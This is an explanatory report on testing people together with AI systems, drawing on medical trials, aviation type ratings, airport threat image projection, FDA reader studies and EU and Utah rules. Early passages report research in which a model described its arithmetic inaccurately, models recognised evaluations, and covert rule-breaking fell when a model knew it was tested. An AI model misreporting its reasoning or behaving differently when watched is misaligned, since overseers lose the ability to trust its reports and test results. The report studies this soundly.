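Researchers cannot watch a dog recognise an odour step by step, but they can record every calculation inside an AI model. Those calculations are difficult to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of the steps by which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of calculations estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Yet when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

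The researchers could compare the model's explanation with its actual calculation, which a user reading the reply cannot do. The same kind of work might reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant cue. With dogs, researchers have to guess what the cue is before they can test for it.

This makes it somewhat easier to borrow from handler-animal teams, because evaluators can add another source of evidence to the test results, though it does not replace them. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a complete account of the model would not show whether the person using it notices its mistakes.

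### Recognising a test

Test results are a guide to ordinary work only if the agent behaves much the same way in both. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked AI models which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group would do so 92 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

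*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they recognised that they were being tested. A good test result could therefore overstate how well a model behaves at work.

Dogs can present a similar problem without knowing what a test is, because they search less well where they have stopped expecting a reward. Dog programmes can hide samples during ordinary work, and AI evaluators could similarly place seeded cases (test items with known answers) among a user's real tasks.

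The method is harder to apply to AI. Those dogs relied largely on the place, which an assessor can change, but a model may pick up clues from the wording of the task, its accompanying documents or an unusually tidy problem. A double-blind test would not remove these clues. The seeded cases would also have to resemble the user's ordinary work so closely that the model could not tell them apart.

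## Does testing an AI model alone predict how people perform with it?

A hospital that buys an AI model because of its test score assumes that the score predicts how well staff will perform with the model. Researchers can check this assumption by giving the same cases to the model alone, to people alone and to people using the model.

### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well ordinary people use language models to decide what to do about an illness. They posted the study in April 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

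Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions a patient ought to consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain to play the patients and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or what they already knew.

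When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the fourth group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

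The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the full scenario. Users often didn't tell them enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary details, and users supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two users described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

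An even larger loss came after the model had made a correct suggestion. Participants' final answers contained a relevant condition only about half as often as their conversations did. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39 per cent were right, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Dog handlers can fail in the same two ways, by not bringing the dog to the right locker or by walking on when the dog hesitates there.

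The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the models' 94.9 per cent depended on a complete description written by doctors, which a patient at home does not have. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first words and a usable description the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by asking questions. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. The participants were also acting, and someone with a real headache can notice symptoms that no script mentions. But the fourth group used the same scripts, so acting cannot explain why people did worse with a model than without one.

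All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. Without human users, it is hard to find out whether that is enough. Bean and colleagues tried replacing the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, but how often they did so in each scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. Medical exam questions predicted people's results no better. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on questions about a scenario's conditions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the scenario itself.

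### Exam questions with a chatbot

Medical advice might be a special case, because patients don't know which symptoms matter. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied users who could see the whole question. It tested GPT-4o and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning from a standard AI benchmark. It also had online workers answer some questions alone and others after chatting with one of the models.

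On its own, GPT-4o led the other model by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, that lead shrank to between 5 and 9 points. Users caught some of the weaker model's mistakes, and they lost some of GPT-4o's advantage by asking incomplete or ambiguous questions.

The models' scores also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If users had been as accurate as the model on each question, the correlation would have been around 0.9, even with the noise in the data. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

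Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the same data to see whether some people are better than others at working with AI. They found that answering the questions well alone and using the model well were related but separate abilities, with a correlation of at most about 0.64. People whose messages took more account of what the model might know or misunderstand got better results with it, though they were no better at answering alone. Testing the person and the model separately would therefore miss part of what makes the pair succeed. The findings describe people in general and can't be used to rank individuals, because each participant answered only a few questions alone.

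A model that scores worse than people can still help them do better. In Riedl and Weidmann's study, the weaker model answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly by itself, while people alone answered 55.5 per cent correctly. Yet they estimate that using the model improved people's results by 16 percentage points.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether people using GPT-4o outperform GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that the model alone was 71 per cent accurate across all subjects and that its users did better. Chang and colleagues found that users did significantly worse than the model in maths when the model, tested alone, could write out its reasoning instead of answering with a single letter. The papers used different questions and may also have tested the model differently. A test that handicaps the model when it works alone makes the team of person and model look better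 by comparison.

### When do two do better than one?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. They used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can compare studies with different measures. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

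The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review that discusses the analysis, combinations did better than people alone where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. A person who is better at the task than the AI can usually tell which of its suggestions to use, while a person who is worse will sometimes overrule a correct answer.

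Generative AI has not changed this picture much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the first one. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

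Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for the AI alone, so most experiments on working with AI cannot show whether the person was needed. The second figure slightly understates how well teams did, because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever was inflated by chance. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, it lags behind the newest models. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average is a good forecast for a particular job.

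### Doctors who had the right answer on the screen

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Access made almost no difference to how well they did, although the model alone did far better than either group.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used the newer GPT-5 and difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses per case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could change their answer. The paper also reports the results of a trial by Everett and colleagues, who tried two ways for doctors and an AI to collaborate.

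| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the kidney trial, doctors gave 178 wrong first answers when GPT-5's suggestion was right. They corrected 85 and left the other 93 wrong.

Doctors who are cautious about accepting a model's corrections can do worse than the model alone, even if it never misleads them. Suppose a doctor is right in 60 of 100 cases and a model in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will be right in 32 of the 40 cases the doctor gets wrong. If the doctor accepts half of these corrections and never follows a bad suggestion, the pair will get 76 cases right. Copying every model answer would give 80, and knowing exactly when to switch would give 92.

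Before seeing the AI's suggestion, doctors in the AI group gave the right answer only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent in the group without AI, even though they had been assigned to the groups at random. Some may have made less effort because they knew a suggestion was coming. If so, comparing answers before and after the suggestion exaggerates how much the AI helped, and comparing the two groups is more reliable.

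Clinicians also leave good advice unused at work. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care. A language model built into the medical records commented on the officers' notes and raised a red alert for anything it classified as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered 92 per cent safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent. The experts judged 72 per cent of the officers' decisions about the advice to be unjustified.

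The officers with AI kept better notes and wrote more appropriate treatment plans. But treatment failed for about 2 per cent of patients in both groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Even when an alert is correct and the officer acts on it, the patient may not recover any sooner, so a good model score does not guarantee better results for patients.

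Sometimes the person contributes very little. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model found the right diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for students without one. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85 per cent of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did. The students with the model are unlikely to have known much more about the disease than the others, so they were probably passing on the model's answer.

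### When the AI is wrong

Someone who repeats every answer an AI gives will also repeat its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

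*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of each group looked at the suggestions.

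Doctors given sound suggestions scored 84.9 per cent, and those given some suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since the errors affected only half the cases, the loss on those cases must have been about 28 points if scores on the others were unchanged. Bad advice therefore lowered doctors' scores even after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training reduced the effect.

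*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same gap, though its results are more encouraging. Trained doctors in this trial scored 71 per cent with a language model and 43 per cent without. Bentegeac and colleagues cite this as evidence for training users, because Goh's doctors, who had no such course, gained almost nothing. But all 60 doctors in this trial had AI training, and only access to the model was randomised. The doctors, cases and unaided scores also differed from Goh's, and any of these differences could explain the larger gain. A proper test would randomly assign the training and then plant errors for both groups.

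The planted-error trial also cannot separate two kinds of harm. A doctor who receives a wrong suggestion misses the help a right one would have given, and may also abandon a correct diagnosis. Only a comparison with doctors who have no AI can distinguish the two. Other studies have compared people with and without AI advice. Riedl and Weidmann examined an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer with an explanation but could not converse with it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong advice than with none.

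The kidney trial is only weak evidence against this. Just one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion, but the 69 appear to include every correct first answer, even those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so we can learn little from the figure about how doctors respond to bad advice. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may still protect doctors somewhat, just as a dog handler who has to call the alert before learning the answer cannot adjust the call later.

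*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports mixed results from other attempts to improve people's reliance on AI. Some force users to stop and think before accepting an answer, and others give them an explanation. Explanations have often increased over-reliance, yet in *AutoAnalysis* people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Both findings could be true, because if an explanation makes people agree with the AI more often, it will raise their average score as long as the AI is usually right, but lower their score on the cases where the AI is wrong. An average over ordinary cases would hide the second effect.

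These experiments used far more errors than a good model makes. A doctor who meets one wrong suggestion in fifty has less reason to check than one who meets three in six, much as dogs search less thoroughly where they rarely find anything. But a short test with a good model may contain no errors. If a model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, 36 per cent of tests with fifty random cases will have none, so those tests cannot measure whether the user would have noticed one.

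### Mammograms: giving each partner a different job

The clearest success comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with the AI or to the usual two readers. They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

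Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The researchers know about many of the misses because they followed up for two years. Police records of drug dogs almost never include misses.

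The drop in interval cancers could be due to chance. The true rate might be anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, and the trial was designed only to show that it was not more than 20 per cent higher. Screening with AI found an estimated 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the next two years. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms in that time, and finding them early may or may not help the women who have them.

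MASAI shows that radiologists with this software do at least as well as two radiologists, with much less work. It had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it does not show that the radiologists improved on the software. But the arrangement avoids some of the trouble in the doctors' trials, because the software saves much of the work by assigning mammograms to readers, which doesn't require a radiologist to change a diagnosis on its advice. In *AutoAnalysis*, too, teams that divided the work did better than other teams, though the experiments may also have differed in other ways. In November 2026, CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* reported on a new programme that is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

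### What happens when the AI is switched off

People who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that helps doctors spot adenomas. From then on, colonoscopies were randomly assigned to be done with or without the AI.

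The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after that date. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after, The ASCO Post reports. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

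Nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, or the doctors may have been busier. The study had no centres that did not introduce AI, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. The detection rate is also not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. With only 19 doctors, large changes in a few could account for much of the result.

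Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Romańczyk told *Fortune* that over-reliance might be part of the explanation (Rogelberg, 2025). A doctor used to the software pointing out growths may look less carefully when it is off, but still be able to recognise an adenoma as well as ever. The bomb dogs that stopped finding targets at their workplace had a similar problem, since they found every target elsewhere. Researchers could distinguish lost skill from less careful searching by testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas. Doctors who do badly only in the clinic need to change how they search, while those who also do badly on the recordings need to practise recognising adenomas.

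A few months of data from four centres cannot establish that AI erodes skill, but the possible harm is serious enough to check for. If people must be able to carry on when the software fails, they need to be tested both with the AI and without it.

### Which tasks need a team test?

Testing the model alone is enough when nobody can change its output before it takes effect and the test cases resemble the real ones. For example, if software sorts scans into queues and nobody reviews the order, testers can run it on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses. Adding people to the test would tell them nothing more about the sorting. In MASAI, testers could have used old scans to check how often the risk score would send a cancer to a single reader, but they needed radiologists to learn whether that reader would find it.

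A team test may be unnecessary even when a person works with the model. If a clerk accepts nearly every answer, the team's score will be close to the model's. An employer can confirm this with a small trial, counting how often the clerk changes an answer and how often the change improves it. If the changes are rare or mostly harmful, the employer should stop describing the clerk as a safeguard. It could let the model do that step alone, or give the clerk work where a person's contribution helps.

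But an AI that scores higher alone cannot always work without a person. GPT-5 got 77 per cent of the kidney cases right because someone had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and written up the findings. Bean's models needed the same kind of help. When a person has to supply the information, the "AI alone" score measures an arrangement that does not exist outside the experiment.

A team test is necessary when the user decides what to tell the model, chooses between its suggestions or is supposed to catch its mistakes. That covers most medical advice and diagnosis, and probably much legal and office work, which these trials did not test. The result also depends on how the software presents its answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised study in radiology, found that the format of the advice had a large effect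 on doctors' accuracy. A team that passes with one screen design may therefore do worse after a redesign, even with the same person and model.

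## Where are people and automated systems already assessed together?

Airlines, airports and medical regulators all test people together with machines, but the approval may go to the person or the machine. An airline pilot qualifies to fly a type of aircraft, whereas a successful study with radiologists helps get a piece of software onto the market.

| Field | Test | Approval goes to | Reason for a new test |
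|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flying | A pilot flies one type of aircraft | The pilot, for that type | Six or twelve months have passed, or the aircraft has changed |
| Airport X-ray screening | A screener looks for fake threats in real bags | The screener | A low score |
| AI that marks medical images | A group of doctors reads images with and without it | The software | A significant change to the software |
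| High-risk AI in the EU | No joint test, though staff must be competent | The AI system | A substantial change to the system |
| AI prescribing in Utah | A physician reviews the AI's prescriptions | The company's AI, for acne | Review continues on a weekly sample |

### Airline pilots

In the United States, the captain of a large aircraft or a jet needs a type rating as well as a general licence, under the federal rule in eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*. Pilots earn this rating, an entry on the licence for one type of aircraft, by training on that type and passing a test. They can do some of this in a simulator, but eCFR's *Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* requires the simulator to represent the same type.

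The rating is permanent, but a pilot must also pass regular checks to keep flying for an airline. The rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Proficiency checks* requires a captain to have passed a check in the aircraft type within the past twelve months, and to have passed a check or completed an approved simulator course within the past six. These checks show that the pilot can still fly the aircraft they learned to fly for the rating. Drug-dog programmes use one yearly certificate as both the initial qualification and the recurring check.

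A type rating covers every aircraft of that type, because the manufacturer builds them to be alike. This approach suits AI better than the dog certificate does, since copies of a model are even more alike than two aircraft of the same type.

Automation can narrow what a pilot is approved to fly, though. Some newer aircraft have "simplified flight controls", which leave more of the handling to the automation. Their pilots need training and an instructor's endorsement for the specific model, presumably because skill with one manufacturer's automation may not carry over to another's.

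### When the aircraft changes

When manufacturers modify their aircraft, the Flight Standardization Board, a group within the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides whether pilots can keep flying them without further training. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) explains how the board sorts changes into five levels, from A to E. At level E, the changed aircraft needs its own type rating.

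The Board can usually approve a higher maximum weight, more passenger seats or a minor electronics upgrade from a study on paper alone, provided the aircraft handles as before.

For larger changes, the Board tests the aircraft with pilots who regularly fly the old version and have had no training on the new one. They fly a set of manoeuvres in the old version, to show how well they normally perform, and then in the new one. If they perform acceptably without training, the two versions handle alike. If they fail, the new version normally goes to level E.

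Two versions of an aircraft that handle alike may still have different systems, so pilots next take the training that the manufacturer proposes for the differences. They then must pass a check and fly realistic trips, with ordinary weather, routes and air traffic control. The FAA adds the trips because a check samples a pilot's skills only in a "limited and highly structured environment". Dog programmes have the same problem when they try to predict how well a team will work from its certification test.

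These tests use pilots' performance to judge the training and the aircraft. If pilots keep failing, and the Board can't attribute the failures to one person having a bad day, it concludes that the training is inadequate or the aircraft is too different. An AI supplier could test an update in much the same way, by giving it to experienced users of the old version without telling them what had changed.

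The manufacturer lists the differences and proposes the tests, so the test pilots may never examine a difference that it leaves out or plays down. Boeing's 737 MAX shared a type rating with earlier 737s, and pilots could move to it after a short computer course that did not mention MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

Congress later required the Board to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience when it evaluates large passenger aircraft, as FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports. This is sensible because an expert test pilot may cope with a fault that would overwhelm an average crew. But the manufacturer and the FAA still agree on how many pilots take part, and a handful of pilots could easily miss a problem that affects one crew in twenty.

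An airline can also ask for an exception to the usual checks for pilots who fly two closely related aircraft. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), it must show that the exception would be equally safe and specify how often its pilots will take checks and which manoeuvres the checks will include.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airport screeners look for weapons that are almost never there, so a system called threat image projection adds fake ones. It inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake image; otherwise, colleagues inspect the bag.

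The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* cites a 1964 remark that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals for radar operators and industrial inspectors. In 2000, when American airports were about to adopt the system, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the system would record every screener's responses and someone would copy them to a Zip disk for the FAA every three months.

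Projection is the closest existing match to the harmless odour samples that NPSA suggests hiding during a bomb dog's real searches. Both give the searcher an occasional success and reveal misses that would otherwise stay unknown. Projection takes far fewer resources per test, so a supervisor can collect hundreds of results for each screener.

The number of fake threats each screener sees matters because they vary a lot in difficulty, and a screener with a low score may just have had hard ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined this using nearly 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression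 or for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

If a set of images has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as large has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, 400 would give 2.8 / 3.1, or about 0.9. The airport's data fitted this formula well, but the number of images needed roughly doubled over the four years.

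| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Screeners with too few | Images needed, last half-year | Screeners with too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

By the end, no screener had seen enough images in six months for the most demanding standard. Screeners were finding more than 90 per cent of the fake threats, so their scores had bunched near the top and no longer distinguished them well. They may have become better at the job, or they may have memorised the pictures, as the Labrador in the prostate-cancer study seems to have memorised its urine samples. An average screener saw about 345 fake threats every six months, drawn from two libraries of roughly 1,000 pictures each, and the airport had to replace only a tenth of the pictures each year. Buser and colleagues could not tell which explanation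 was right, but they advise replacing the easiest pictures when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing. The researchers cite earlier work in which screeners at one airport considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic, so they compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these. The odds of success were nearly 50 per cent higher for screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation above average, which would take a screener from 79 to about 85 per cent.

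The projection score therefore gives some indication of how well screeners find real threats, but it overstates their performance, because they found more of the fake threats than of the real items. The comparison used projection scores from up to six months before or after each covert test, so it shows that the two results are correlated but does not quite show that the score predicts later test results.

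The system at this airport could not measure false alarms either. It recorded only the total number of other rejected bags, many of which contained items such as oversized shampoo bottles. Systems for checked luggage can show complete prepared images of bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure both missed threats and false alarms.

To assess individual screeners, Hofer and Schwaninger recommended pooling a large amount of data and using a big, representative library of threats in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005). Quality control of the images matters too. In *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the contractor QinetiQ describes reviewing them in Britain on behalf of the authorities.

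Airports still need covert tests. Projection tests only how screeners read the X-ray image, while a covert test can also show whether staff search a bag properly afterwards. A screener who has only ever seen fake threats may also relax when the system indicates that a suspicious object is not one of them, even though it might be a real threat.

The method is also limited as a model for AI evaluation because the X-ray machines in this study had no automatic explosive detection, so they gave screeners no advice to accept or reject. The scores therefore measure how well people find threats in an image, but not how well they notice when a machine is wrong.

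### Reader studies

Medical regulators test doctors together with software that advises them. In a reader study, several doctors each read many scans with and without the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to run one in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its current guidance for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. The guidance is not binding, but federal rules cover some of this software, including programs that look for breast cancer or lung nodules. For these programs, the manufacturer must show that the software improves readers' performance, not just that it performs well alone.

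The usual measures are sensitivity, which is the hit rate, and specificity, the share of healthy patients the reader correctly clears. The FDA also recommends a measure that covers the whole range of readers, from those reluctant to report disease to those quick to report it. It therefore does not reward readers just for reporting more often, and in this it is like d′ for the dog teams.

Studies of doctors reading scans with software commonly use one of two designs. If doctors will consult the software only after their own reading, they record an answer without it, then see its marks and answer again. If they will have the software on throughout, they read half the cases with it and half without. At least four weeks later, when they should have forgotten the scans, they switch which half they read with the software.

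The first design is quicker but easier to distort, because doctors who know that help is coming may try less hard on the first reading. The kidney specialists may have done this before they saw GPT-5's suggestions. The FDA suggests skipping the second reading for some randomly chosen cases and telling the doctor only after the first answer. Because any case might be one of these, the doctor has a reason to try on the first reading.

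Other precautions resemble those for dogs. The test cases must be separate from the ones used to develop the software, and the FDA discourages reusing them for a new version. If a manufacturer reuses some, it should keep those cases from its developers, limit how often each one appears and recruit new readers. The doctors who establish the right answers should not also be readers in the study.

The studies are still artificial. Cancer is so rare in screening that a realistic set of scans would have to be enormous. Manufacturers may therefore add extra cases, and readers who notice may become more willing to report disease. Readers also know that no patient will suffer from a mistake. A trial in real clinics, like the Swedish one on mammography, avoids these problems but takes years and many thousands of patients.

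### The software passes, not the doctor

A successful reader study helps the manufacturer sell its product. It doesn't certify the doctors who took part, and it involves none of the doctors who will use the software later. The FDA asks for readers representative of those users, so the result estimates how well a typical reader will do.

Some doctors can do worse with the software even when the average improves. Suppose eight of the ten doctors in a study find 4 percentage points more cancers with the software, while the other two find 6 points fewer. The average gain is 2 points, and the product may well pass. A hospital that employs doctors like the last two would be better off without it, but would not learn this from the study.

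The FDA has defended its checks against pressure to relax them. In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to let manufacturers that already had a cleared product market certain new radiology software without a new review. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and proposes training requirements and monitoring after release as safeguards.

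In April 2026 the FDA refused the petition, which had argued, among other things, that radiologists would readily notice if a change had made the software less safe or effective. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that a doctor often doesn't know the truth about a patient when the software gives its result. For example, it may take a biopsy to find out whether the software marked a screening mammogram correctly. This is a good reply, and it applies to any job where people rarely learn whether the AI was correct.

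The FDA also said that over several years it had put every application in one product category on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many came from manufacturers that already had a similar product on the market but evidently had not learned from it how to test the next one. For planned updates, the agency suggests that a manufacturer agree in advance on which changes it will make and how it will check them.

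The principle behind reader studies now has international support. In 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice. One is that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model in isolation. However, this principle applies to developing medical devices and includes no test for individual users.

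### What the EU asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk AI, such as systems that help select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

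Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. The organisations must also monitor how the systems work and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

These duties require overseers to be competent, but neither article obliges an employer to measure how often a particular overseer catches the system's mistakes, or how well the two perform together. An employer might point to a training course as evidence of competence, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken one and still did worse when given planted errors. An employer that wanted to go further could use the logs to see how often overseers changed the system's output, but someone would still have to find out which changes were right.

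When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a stronger safeguard than one overseer, but two people who see the same misleading match may make the same mistake, just as two dogs trained on the same samples may.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

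### A hundred patients, then five hundred

Utah is trying to build trust in stages. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

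Acne is a reasonable place to start because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should do limited harm. The early stages also produce evidence from real patients while someone can still step in, which neither a laboratory study nor a training requirement does.

But if the physician finds no serious mistake among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that the physician would recognise every mistake. A physician who sees the AI's choice before making their own may just agree with it, and approvals would then be weak evidence about the judgement of either. For a random share of patients, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

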